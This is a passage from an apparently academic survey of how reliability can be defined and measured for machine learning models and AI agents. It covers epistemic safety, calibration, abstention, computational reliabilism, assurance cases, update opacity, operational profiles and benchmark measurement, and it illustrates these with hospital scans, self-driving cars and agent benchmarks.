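A model can also do well on similar cases for a bad reason. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) discusses a model that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The training images of patients with and without Covid came from different collections, and the model partly relied on the amount of space above the patients' shoulders. Vandenburgh argues that even if such a model were usually right, its users wouldn't know that its answers were right.

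A model's answer can be correct by luck, like the belief of someone who looks at a stopped clock at the moment it shows the correct time. On one popular account, knowledge requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. For a model, the answer must also be true in similar situations where the model would give the same answer. A model that identifies gulls by the water behind them fails this test, because it would also call a warbler in front of water a gull.

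Safety depends on the surroundings as well as the model. Vandenburgh imagines a model that distinguishes Covid patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, the model's Covid diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. By the same reasoning, a model has to resist only the attacks that are likely where people use it.

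Vandenburgh's argument also counts against Buijsman's suggestion to measure similarity by the distance between inputs. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, the situation would be almost the same, but most pixels in the X-ray could be different.

Vandenburgh uses "reliable" to mean usually correct and argues that trust requires more, even if the model has a history of successful use. A hospital could reasonably reply that, as long as the model's shortcut keeps working, it only cares how often the model fails on its own patients. But a model that depends on patients' posture could start failing when a radiographer positions them differently. Still, requiring knowledge before acting may be too strict, since doctors often have to treat people before they know what is wrong.

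#### Calibration relative to tests

A 2026 proposal, *A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning*, argues that "calibration is always relative to a class of tests" and that no single group of cases is the correct one. Verma makes the same argument with an example about rain. A forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day, and it rains on half of all days. Suppose people can buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Someone who knows nothing else can't expect to make money. But someone who knows that it rains on 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days can buy tickets in summer and sell them in winter, for an average profit of 30 cents each. So the forecasts pass a calibration test that ignores the season but fail one that takes it into account.

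Some tests are still better than others. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella in July should use the 80%. Verma also notes that if nobody can beat a forecaster, the forecasts may be good or the people betting against them may know too little. A developer could therefore make a poor model look calibrated by choosing weak tests, much as comparing a model with a poor predecessor could make a small improvement look like reliability. A useful claim of calibration would list the tests the model passed, for example by age group, hospital and type of scanner.

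### Problems with abstention

Requiring a minimum coverage is the simplest way to rule out a model that always abstains, just as it is with a fixed limit on failures. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which cases to answer and another to decide how many possible answers to list, and looks for the shortest lists that meet set levels of coverage and risk. Without the preference for short lists, a model could meet both levels by listing every possible diagnosis for every patient.

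If a model must answer at least 50% of cases and fail on at most 1% of those it answers, D passes by answering everything. A gets 60 of every 100 cases right, so it could pass too if it had a selector that could pick out 50 of those 60. Its answers would then be worth relying on, but calling A reliable would be misleading without adding that it answers only half of the cases.

Another remedy is to assign a cost to abstention, as *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) does. The cost rule for fixed limits then applies to each case. If a doctor's check costs 20 dollars and catches every failure, and an undetected failure costs 2,000, the model should abstain and refer the case to the doctor whenever its chance of failing is above 1%. This requires a good estimate of that chance, so poor calibration leads the model to refer the wrong cases.

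#### When conditions change

A model's confidence is most likely to mislead people when they need it most. Gao and colleagues warn that a model's assessment of itself is accurate only while the data match its assumptions. In regions with no training data, some models do no better than guessing but still report high confidence.

A more cautious selector can refer unfamiliar cases to people, but the model may then answer very few cases itself. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) gives a limit on how many cases are rejected. If a model rejects at most 5% of cases like those it trained on, and the new distribution differs from the old one by 20 percentage points on a standard measure, it will reject at most 25% of the new cases. For models that give a range instead of a single number, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution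 shift* (2026) points out that a guarantee is of little use if the ranges are too wide to guide a decision.

Monitoring can show when this is happening. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) tracks coverage and selective risk over a moving window of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the risk. This requires the correct answers for a sample of those cases, which can take months to get in medicine.

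#### When people can't keep up

Abstention also depends on someone having time for the cases the model declines. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 scans a day and its radiologists can read 500. At 50% coverage, they can just manage the scans the model declines. If a new scanner makes the model abstain on 700, either 200 scans go unread each day or the radiologists hurry and make more mistakes. Patients would get worse care even if the model's selective risk stayed at 1%.

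The hospital can set the minimum coverage from the number of scans its staff can read, which here gives 50%. If the model has to answer 200 scans that it would otherwise have declined to meet this minimum, its failure rate may go over the limit. The hospital needs a plan for this agreed in advance, such as bringing in extra radiologists or going back to the old scanner.

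## Reliable because of how the model was built and checked

In 1979, the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. This view explains how people can be justified in believing what they see without knowing how their eyes work.

The idea is appealing because nobody fully understands how a large machine learning model works either. If developers built and checked a model well, perhaps people can call it reliable without looking inside it. On this view, the failure rates of models A to D are not enough to show which are reliable, because a buyer also needs to know how developers made them and who checked them.

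### Computational reliabilism

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán applies Goldman's idea to algorithms. Under Durán's "computational reliabilism", a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. Most of its outputs must be true, or accurate enough for the purpose, and its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it using "reliability indicators". Reliability depends on the algorithm's tendency to give true outputs, so a lucky run of correct answers wouldn't make a poor algorithm reliable.

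Durán sorts the indicators into three groups:

- technical features, such as the quality of the data, the choice of design and the results of validation tests
- scientific knowledge, including the theories and expertise that went into the algorithm
- acceptance by expert communities after debate, replication and further testing

The main medical example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for possible treatments. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a candidate for treating Covid-19. Its search method had a good record on similar problems, and the system drew on established knowledge about diseases, genes and drugs. Other scientists objected that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, such as the one that causes shingles. The researchers largely accepted this concern for some patients, and later laboratory tests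 supported their belief in the drug. Durán argues that if the suggestion had come from a system with no built-in medical knowledge, nobody should have believed it until scientists had connected it to what they knew about Covid-19 and run clinical trials.

Durán doesn't think accuracy is enough to make a model reliable. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a model to distinguish criminals from other people by their ID photos. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Durán still considers it unreliable because it used none of what researchers know about crime, including how far the definition of a criminal depends on law and society. Such knowledge can give people a reason to doubt a model before anyone has collected more photos. Someone who judges models only by their failure rates could reply that a larger and more varied set of photos might also have exposed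 the problem, and Durán too wonders whether the accuracy would have held up.

### The learning ensemble

Durán gives Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, as an example of an algorithm that may be reliable only locally. It succeeded commercially in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to the local doctors' best judgement.

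This difference is central to the account that Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, base on the way drugs come into use. Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly how they work. They can do so because researchers have established the dose, the kind of patient and the outcome for which a drug is useful. Ratti and Zuchowski propose collecting similar information about a model, which they call a "learning ensemble". It has three parts:

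- **Boundaries:** the circumstances in which developers built the model, including its data, hardware and intended users.
- **Performance:** the model's results, including results for subgroups, and the reasons for choosing those measures.
- **Function:** what the model is for, with evidence that its outputs serve that purpose.

A model has "ensemble-reliability" if it tends to give adequate outputs in its original setting, and "use-reliability" if it does so in a new one. A hospital thinking of buying D would compare its patients, scanners and staff with those in D's records. If they were similar, it could expect a failure rate of around 6 in 1,000, but it could infer much less from D's record if they were very different.

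A well-known pneumonia model shows why a model's function matters. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia, which was true in the data because hospitals treated those patients aggressively. A hospital that used the rankings to decide who needed treatment could have withheld the care that lowered their risk. The predictions were accurate for patients who received that care, but the decision required knowing their risk without it. Ratti and Zuchowski argue that proper records of what the data represented could have revealed this problem.

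#### Avoiding known failures

Information in a learning ensemble can support a model by giving people a reason to expect adequate outputs or by showing that developers have avoided a known kind of failure. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a 2020 study whose model seemed to identify cancers with 95–100% accuracy from microbial DNA in tumours. Other researchers later showed that the apparent microbial signatures came from errors in the data, including human DNA misidentified as microbial. Microbial databases were already known for this kind of contamination, so a careful check of the data could have revealed the problem.

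But avoiding a known failure shows only that a model is more reliable than it would otherwise have been. Suppose A's developers removed mislabelled scans from its training data, and this cut its failures from 45 cases in 100 to 40. The check was worthwhile, but A still fails far too often for high-stakes use. Being better than the model it would have been, like being better than a poor predecessor, doesn't show that A is reliable enough to use.

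This limits how much the learning ensemble can establish. Ratti and Zuchowski's summary lists fourteen components, and nine of them only rule out known failures. Of the five that can give positive support, three concern the model's performance (its overall results, its results for subgroups and its reported uncertainty). So even an account that focuses on how developers built a model depends heavily on how well the model performs.

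### Assurance cases

Engineers can use a system's design and construction to justify confidence in it by writing an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is dependable enough for a particular use. The argument starts with a main claim, such as that the system will cause serious harm no more than once in a million uses. It then breaks that claim into smaller ones and supports them with evidence, such as test results and analyses of the design.

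Bloomfield and Rushby describe three checks that such a case should include. The specification must meet the system's safety requirements, the finished system must match the specification, and anything else in the system must not cause unacceptable harm. The second check is especially hard for a large neural network. Developers usually have no formal specification of what a tumour or a pedestrian looks like, and nobody can trace the network's behaviour through the millions or billions of numbers set in training.

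Because testing can't demonstrate extremely low failure rates, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that very high confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works and how it could cause harm. Nobody understands a learned component that well, so they propose relying on it as little as possible and making safety depend on a simpler component, called a guard.

For example, a drone could use machine learning to fly while a conventional navigation system checks that it stays within permitted airspace. If the drone is about to leave, a conventional guidance system takes over. Engineers don't need to understand the learned component to argue that the drone will stay in its airspace. Similarly, a hospital could guard a model that recommends drug doses with a simple program that blocks any dose above a safe maximum. The program would prevent overdoses, but it wouldn't detect when the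 model recommended the wrong drug.

#### When a guard needs to see

Guards are much harder to build when they have to recognise objects. A guard for a self-driving car has to locate pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and it never established her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications would have had the same problem.

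One alternative is an emergency brake that uses radar and simple rules. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, think engineers could provide strong assurance for such a brake in limited conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But it might brake harshly when slowing slightly would be enough, or cause a rear-end collision. They therefore suggest adding a second learned system between the main one and the brake. If the main system mistook a dangerous object for a cardboard box, the second might still treat it as a possible hazard and change lanes early. Nobody would have to prove that the second system was safe, because its purpose would be to make emergency braking less common.

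Another option is to make the job easier. A driverless shuttle bus on its own track, for example, doesn't need to recognise other traffic. There may be no such option for a model that reads scans, since no simple program can tell whether it has missed a tumour. The check would have to come from a doctor, or from another learned model that might miss the same tumours.

Assurance cases can also become a formality. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that they risk becoming disconnected from the understanding people need to make responsible decisions. Bloomfield proposes that the people involved write down what they understand about the system so that others can challenge that understanding.

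### Unsettled standards

Grote and colleagues suspect that computational reliabilism presupposes what it is meant to provide. They describe an earlier version with four safeguards: verification and validation, robustness tests, a history of successful use, and expert knowledge. The last two work only in a field with settled standards for judging evidence, and new models can disrupt those standards. For example, judges and scholars disagree about how much courts should rely on algorithmic risk estimates. If experts don't know how to assess a model, their acceptance of it is weak evidence that it is reliable.

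Durán's account does allow standards to change, because communities can revise indicators through debate, as scientists did when they argued over baricitinib. This is a good reply when people can settle the debate with evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as a clinical trial. Ratti and Zuchowski can also point to medical reporting guidelines that already have versions for AI. The reply is weaker for models that predict reoffending, because people disagree about whether arrest records measure crime. Even in medicine, Grote and colleagues note that randomised trials of models raise methodological problems that drug trials don't.

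Another difficulty is the breadth of the indicators, which include even the epistemic standards of the scientific community, as *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) points out. The paper argues that rigorous science also needs information about the nature and source of a model's errors. Without this information, computational reliabilism's assessments of reliability will be inadequate, but if it includes the information, it can no longer avoid the problem that models are opaque.

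### Good processes and bad models

A good process can produce a bad model. Suppose a developer's methods produce a model like C 19 times out of 20 and a model like A the other time. The methods would be equally good in both cases, and the design records might look much the same, but a short test would almost certainly distinguish the two models. A has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of passing all of twenty independent cases, while C has about a 90% chance.

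Durán can avoid calling the bad model reliable, because the definition requires true outputs as well as good methods. But then it is unclear what the methods add to the definition. If they are evidence that a model will give true outputs, computational reliabilism is mainly an account of how to find out whether a model is reliable. *From Hallucination to Reliability* supports this reading by distinguishing a process's reliability from people's knowledge of it. If good methods are instead part of what reliability means, a model that was built carelessly but never failed would be unreliable. That seems wrong, although a buyer would have good reason not to trust such a model until it had a long record.

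The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that one sufficiently terrible error can be a reason to stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if it barely changes the overall success rate. For example, a face-recognition system with an excellent record might wrongly place an innocent person at a crime scene.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies that such errors occur because an indicator was inadequate, incorrect or missing. In the Ariane 5 explosion, for example, the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large a number for the software reused from Ariane 4 to store. Durán argues that formal verification, a mathematical check of the software, would have caught the mistake.

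This reply is convincing for Ariane 5, where engineers could have done the check before launch. It is less helpful for a learned model whose errors nobody can explain. After any disaster, an investigator can probably name a check that would have prevented it, but to protect patients, developers need to know before a model fails which checks are missing.

### Updates that users can't see

Evidence about how developers built and checked one version of a model may not apply to the next. Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when expert users can't say why a new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input. A doctor might enter the same details for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses. Two hospitals that update their copies separately could also get different diagnoses from the same details at the same time.

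As Ferrario and Hatherley explain, the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment if a change to a high-risk system alters its intended purpose, or if an unplanned change affects its compliance with the rules. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't trigger a new one. A system can therefore comply with the Act even if its behavior changes enough to mislead users.

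In their hypothetical example, a system helps doctors decide whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. The provider retrains it after the hospitals' scanners change. The retrained system is slightly more accurate overall, but it recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and nobody tells the doctors. If a doctor then makes a bad decision, the provider can show that the system met the rules and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

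On Durán's definition, whether the doctor was justified in relying on the system depends on whether the algorithm is reliable, even if the doctor knows nothing about the update. An unannounced update that made the algorithm less reliable could therefore remove the doctor's justification without the doctor noticing. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that if computational reliabilism is to guide action, people need justification relative to them. This usually requires institutions to divide the work of assessment. For example, a doctor could rely on the hospital to check each update, provided that it does so.

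#### When to tell users

Telling users about every update would overwhelm them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. The provider measures several aspects of the system, such as its accuracy and its performance in subgroups. If $m(t_0)$ is the set of measurements when the system first went into use and $m(t_i)$ is the set after update $i$, the provider tells users about the update when

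$$\Delta\bigl(m(t_0),\, m(t_i)\bigr) > \epsilon,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two sets and $\epsilon$ is the chosen threshold. One simple choice for $\Delta$ is the sum of the changes, ignoring whether they are up or down. With a threshold of 0.05, three updates that each lowered accuracy by 0.02 would trigger a notice at the third. Comparing each version only with the last would never trigger one.

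The rule can miss important changes if the provider measures the wrong things. Replacing A with B changes overall accuracy by 0.04, which is below the threshold, although 16 answers in every 100 switch between right and wrong. Recording negative flips as well would add 0.06 and trigger a notice. Someone would still have to update the evidence, because a notice doesn't show that the new version is reliable.

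Assurance cases have the same weakness. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that they traditionally assume that the system and the body of evidence are fairly stable and that people manage any changes. AI systems may change too quickly for people to update the case by hand.

### How the view meets the requirements

Assurance cases can meet the requirement to specify failure, conditions and exposure, because anyone making a claim such as "no more than one serious failure in a million uses" has to state what it covers. They can also require stronger evidence when failures would be more harmful. Computational reliabilism is much vaguer. A is right in 60 cases out of 100 and B in 64, which is literally "most of the time", so both could count as reliable if their developers had used the right indicators. Durán probably wants a higher standard for medicine and allows the choice of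 indicators to depend on what is at stake, but gives no rule for raising the standard.

Under these accounts, a model needs to do more than improve on its predecessor to count as reliable. The evidence is also practical to check, since an auditor can inspect training data and design records in a reasonable time. But those records can justify a claim about very rare failures only if someone understands how the design prevents them. For an opaque model, a guard or test results must justify that claim instead.

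A safety case doesn't guarantee that a system is useful. For example, a self-driving car that never leaves its garage is safe but useless. The learning ensemble therefore requires evidence that a model serves its purpose.

Learning ensembles and assurance cases both record the conditions a claim depends on, which can make it clear when the claim no longer applies. An assurance case can also include early warnings. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that is supposed to stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If cars often come closer, engineers know before anyone is hurt that something is wrong with the cars or the assurance case. A hospital using a diagnostic model could similarly track how often doctors overrule it, and investigate if the rate rises after an update.

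## Where the definitions conflict

A hospital could combine several of these definitions by asking for a low failure rate, sensible referrals and good development records. People would still disagree about whether reliability is a property of a model or only of a particular use of it, whether a failure rate describes reliability well enough, and whether current tests can measure how reliable a model is or only show which model is better.

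### The model or the model in use

Zhao argues that a model's reliability depends partly on how it is used, because two users of the same program can encounter its faults at different rates. Buyers, however, often speak of "a reliable model" as though reliability depended only on the model.

Suppose model D reads scans and has two faults. It always fails on images from an old type of scanner and on images that show a certain metal implant, and it reads everything else correctly.

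| Scans per 1,000 | General hospital | Orthopaedic hospital |
|---|---|---|
| From the old scanner (D fails) | 5 | 0 |
| Showing the implant (D fails) | 1 | 40 |
| All others (D succeeds) | 994 | 960 |
| D's failure probability | 0.6% | 4% |

With a limit of 1%, D is reliable at the general hospital and unreliable at the orthopaedic one, although the model is the same. The gap between C and D also depends on the hospital. If C has only the scanner fault, it fails almost as often as D at the general hospital but never at the orthopaedic one.

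Users can also put the same case to a model in different ways. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing the format of the prompts, but not their meaning, moved an older language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Two users with the same mix of tasks could therefore see different failure rates because they write their prompts differently.

#### Faults that few users meet

In E. N. Adams's 1984 IBM study, mentioned earlier, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. A single customer would probably never encounter one. But if 10,000 customers ran the software continuously, each such fault would cause about two failures a year among them. The company that sells the software can therefore see regular failures from a fault that is negligible for any one user.

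Counting the faults that testers find can also be misleading. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, discuss two releases of a commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults found in testing before release were in modules that later had almost no faults in operation. One explanation is that testers had tested those modules most heavily and removed their faults, but the researchers had no data on testing effort to confirm this.

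#### Hunting for faults and estimating failures

A developer looking for faults picks scans that seem likely to make the model fail. A hospital deciding whether to accept a model needs to know how often it will fail in normal use, so it should test a random sample of its own scans. Zhao calls the developer's search "debug testing" and the hospital's check "acceptance testing", and compares them to driving lessons and a driving exam. An instructor makes a learner repeat difficult manoeuvres, while an examiner checks how the learner copes with ordinary road conditions.

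If D fails on 30 of 100 scans that its developer chose for their difficulty, that doesn't mean it will fail on 30% of a hospital's scans. Hunting for faults also doesn't always produce the most reliable program. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) used mathematical models of simple programs to compare how reliable each kind of testing leaves a program after developers have fixed every failure the tests exposed. Neither kind was always better. Hunting works well if testers guess correctly where the faults are, but it can waste effort on faults that users almost never encounter.

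Frankl and colleagues judge a fault only by how often it causes failures. But in high-stakes use, a fault that could kill someone is worth looking for even if it very rarely causes a failure.

#### What a benchmark win shows

Suppose D's developer releases a successor that can read images from the old scanner but still fails on the implant. On a benchmark with the general hospital's mix of scans, failures drop from 6 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the developer can truthfully announce a sixfold improvement. The orthopaedic hospital still gets 40 failures in 1,000. If the successor had also introduced a fault in reading hip joints, that hospital would be worse off, and a benchmark with few hip scans might barely show the added failures.

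Many benchmarks don't resemble any user's work. Zhao considers benchmarks of difficult tasks closer to debug testing, because they are meant to expose weaknesses. A new model that beats its predecessor on such a benchmark has improved on difficult tasks, but showing that it is more reliable for a particular user also requires evidence that the user meets similar tasks in similar proportions. Unlike the objection about poor predecessors, this problem arises even if the predecessor was good.

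#### Claims that cover every user

There is still a case for treating reliability as a property of the model. Developers sell the same model to thousands of users and can't test it separately for each one. Some comparisons also hold for everybody. If the new model is no more likely than the old one to fail on any kind of case,

$$F_{\text{new}}(x) \le F_{\text{old}}(x) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

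then its failure probability is no higher under any operational profile. D's successor meets this condition, so no hospital would have more failures after switching to it. But the orthopaedic hospital still shouldn't call it reliable. To claim that a model meets a limit for every possible user, a developer would have to show that it meets the limit on each kind of case separately.

A reasonable compromise is for developers to publish failure rates for each kind of case, so that users can weight them by how often each kind occurs in their own work. Users would still have different requirements, but they could state them in the same way. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a common form for this purpose. It defines an agent's reliability as assurance that the agent will stay within its intended limits, and notes that organisations currently set those limits differently.

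A model's reliability can depend as much on human supervision as on the cases it receives. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a method for testing an agent together with its human oversight. The method searches for the cheapest oversight that meets a set reliability target, then checks the result on new cases. An agent might meet the target if a person reviews every payment above 100 dollars but not if it works alone.

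Hospitals could test how much a model's reliability depends on the model itself rather than on where it is used. Each hospital would use the developer's published failure rates and its own mix of cases to predict the number of failures over the next few months, then count them. If the predictions were accurate at very different hospitals, the published rates would be enough for most purposes. Large errors would suggest that local wording, equipment or staff affect reliability too much for the published rates to be enough. Zhao also wants to check operational profiles against later use, but acknowledges that nobody has validated the full approach.

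### The rate of failure or its manner

The engineering definition, with its probability of working without failure, may not suit AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues argue that it doesn't transfer to them directly because it requires three things that agents lack:

- **A clear notion of failure.** An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, or produce an acceptable-looking result that breaks an unstated rule.
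- **A known operational profile.** An agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance.
- **Fixed operating conditions.** The software, data and users around an agent keep changing.

They therefore measure aspects of behaviour such as consistency now and expect formal definitions to develop alongside the measurements. Zhao accepts that language models make all of this harder, but concludes that they need better modelling, "not a different meaning of reliability". People still want to know how likely a service is to meet their requirements in future use.

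The two positions are closer than they sound. Zhao's proposals cover language model services, and Zhao leaves a full framework for agents to future work. Rabanser and colleagues say they agree with a formal approach on the direction of the work but disagree on its order.

Reliability is easier to define for an agent with a narrow job. An airline could define failure for a booking agent as a wrong entry in its database or a broken company rule. It could estimate the operational profile from its records of customer requests, and list the tools and policies in force. This would be much harder for a general assistant, whose tasks might range from planning a wedding to filing a tax return.

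Researchers who postpone the definitions still have to decide what counts as success before they can measure whether an agent succeeds consistently. If they average results over a benchmark's tasks, they also assume an operational profile in which every task is equally common, even if no user's work looks like that.

A definition of failure can include some aspects of how a system fails. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on long business tasks, counts a run as a strict success only if the agent reaches the goal, follows the required process and respects the protection rules, so an agent that gets the right result by an unsafe route has failed. This supports Zhao's position, but it doesn't cover everything that Rabanser and colleagues measure. They also measure whether a person can predict which tasks an agent will fail. No definition of a single failure can include this, because it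 depends on the agent's failures as a group.

One way to test the disagreement is to give two teams the same agent and job description, and ask each to specify the tasks and failures independently. Zhao asks whether assessors could agree on these. If the teams' specifications matched, the engineering definition would be usable for that job. If they differed widely, two failure rates for the same agent might not mean the same thing, and the more limited measurements would be the safer choice for now.

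#### How many nines

Accuracy might also rise so high that how an agent fails stops mattering. An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and have no failures to predict. In their post on the first draft, Rabanser and colleagues consider a weaker version of this argument, that people might tolerate an agent with 99% accuracy even if the other 1% were completely unpredictable. They reply that unattended high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level.

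For an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day, 99% accuracy means ten failures a day, 99.9% means one a day, and 99.999% means one every 100 days. Whether failures are rare enough that it no longer matters how the agent fails depends on what they cost, so no single accuracy threshold works for every job. A perfect warning of every failure could save at most what the failures would have cost undetected. If each failure costs 2,000 dollars, perfect warnings are worth up to 20 dollars per task at 99% accuracy but only 2 cents at 99.999%. If each failure costs 20 million dollars, they are still worth up to 200 dollars per task at 99.999%.

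Requirements in older industries vary just as much. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 demands for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, and 1 failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft flight control. Sizewell B's limit is only three nines (99.9%), but a reactor rarely needs its protection system. At one demand a year, the limit allows an average of one failure every 1,000 years. An agent that did 1,000 tasks a day at the same failure rate would fail once a day on average.

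*ANI-Gamut* (2026) requires five nines of reliability from agents that configure computer networks, meaning a chance of about 1 in 100,000 of damaging an existing service. An agent whose success rate rises from 95% to 97% is still far from ready by that standard. The test also distinguishes an agent that fails harmlessly from one that completes its task but breaks something else, so how an agent fails matters in this test even though the required failure rate is very low.

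#### Results from late 2026

Recent tests of difficult work support the reply by Rabanser and colleagues. In *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computing infrastructure, the best agent used Anthropic's Fable 5. It averaged 89.2% with partial credit but completed only 28 of 36 attempts (77.8%) perfectly. In *BizAgentBench*, published in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest strict success rate, at 64.0%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at 61.3%. These failure rates of 22% to 39% are more than 200 times the 0.1% limit for three nines.

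Repeated runs show that how a model fails still matters at this level. GPT-6 Sol's success rate fell from 61.3% to 40.0% when a task counted only if all three runs succeeded. If every run on every task had had the same independent 61.3% chance of success, only about 23% of tasks would have passed. Its failures were therefore partly concentrated on particular tasks, and a business that could identify those tasks in advance could give them to people.

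The designers of such tests choose demanding tasks, so the same agents may fail much less often on routine work. Newer models may also do better. The tests are too small to show that an agent has reached three nines, though they can show that it falls short. Even a perfect score on 36 attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%.

Rabanser and colleagues expect each further nine to be about as hard as the last. If it took two years to get from 90% to 99%, reaching 99.999% would take another six. This is not a measured trend, and they say that time will tell. To test the expectation, researchers could give each new model the same realistic job, with thousands of cases, and see whether failures keep falling by the same proportion each year or fall faster.

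### A level or only a ranking

A fixed failure limit is useful only if someone can measure whether a model meets it. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied what current agent benchmarks can establish. They use "reliability" in the psychometric sense of how repeatable a measurement is, so a benchmark could score close to 1 on their scale even if every agent failed most of its tasks.

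Their main data came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and covered 29,923 attempts by 54 models on nine benchmarks. Each model ran inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and turns its outputs into actions. Some of the 54 models differed only in how much reasoning they did.

#### Generalizability theory

Hardy and colleagues used generalizability theory, a method from psychological measurement that divides the variation in scores by source. Some variation comes from lasting differences between models, which are the signal. Other variation comes from the choice of tasks or scaffold. This variation can change the models' ranking, for example if one model works unusually well with a particular scaffold, or it can raise or lower all the models' scores together.

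Suppose three models score 80%, 75% and 70% with one scaffold and 60%, 55% and 50% with another. Their order is the same, but a pass mark of 65% would accept all three with the first scaffold and none with the second. Variation that moves all scores together therefore doesn't affect a ranking, but it does affect a claim about a level:

$$\text{ranking reliability} = \frac{S}{S+R}, \qquad \text{score reliability} = \frac{S}{S+R+T},$$

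where $S$ is the variance due to the signal, $R$ is the variance that can change the order, and $T$ is the variance that moves scores together. If $S$ is 4, $R$ is 2 and $T$ is 18, the ranking reliability is 0.67 and the score reliability is 0.17. Score reliability can never be the higher of the two.

Testing on more tasks averages out the effect of which tasks happened to be chosen, but not the effect of using a single scaffold. To average that out, researchers have to test the models with several scaffolds.

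#### Rankings of systems and models

Which differences count as signal depends on what a buyer wants to compare. Someone choosing a finished product should compare complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, while someone interested in the model itself wants differences that persist across scaffolds. The table gives the ranking reliability for both comparisons.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Systems | Models |
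|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Assistance | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Scientific programming | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 |
| GAIA | Assistance | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Web navigation | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Scientific programming | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Software engineering | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 |
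| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 |

All nine benchmarks rank complete systems reliably, but most are much worse at ranking the underlying models. Adding similar tasks would hardly help, since even infinitely many would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

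For a fixed total number of tasks, spreading them over all nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues also checked their pooled estimates against four outside benchmarks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the pooled estimates scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of benchmark scores. Each check involved only 6 to 20 models.

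#### Scores are harder to trust

In a separate analysis of raw scores, score reliability was lower than ranking reliability on all nine benchmarks. On several, score reliability stayed near zero even as adding tasks made the ranking more reliable. Hardy and colleagues call this analysis illustrative, but conclude that these benchmarks don't have enough signal for reliable absolute scores.

This conclusion seems too pessimistic for a buyer who has already chosen a scaffold and can treat its effect as part of the product. Applying their formula for complete systems to the variance shares they report for GAIA gives a score reliability of about 0.99 on the log-odds scale they use for rankings. But that figure is high partly because the systems differ so much from one another, so it doesn't mean each score is precise enough to check against a strict limit. A 60% success rate on a 50-task benchmark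 still has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

#### What this means for relative definitions

These results support using relative definitions in practice. Testing A and B on the same cases cancels much of the noise in the comparison, and using the same scaffold cancels its effect to the extent that it affects both scores equally. A developer may then have good evidence that B is better than A, but not of how often either would fail elsewhere.

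Even in that comparison, the improvement may come from the scaffold if the developer changed it along with the model. A benchmark that ranks a wide range of models well may also fail to distinguish two similar ones, and a new version may be only slightly different from its predecessor. In the pooled analysis, the odds that one of two neighbouring models was better than the other were often close to even.

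A dependable ranking does not answer the objection to relative definitions either. A benchmark could rank D above B and B above A every time, and B would still fail on 36 cases in 100. If nobody can measure how often B fails, a hospital has a reason not to call B reliable, even if B beats A.

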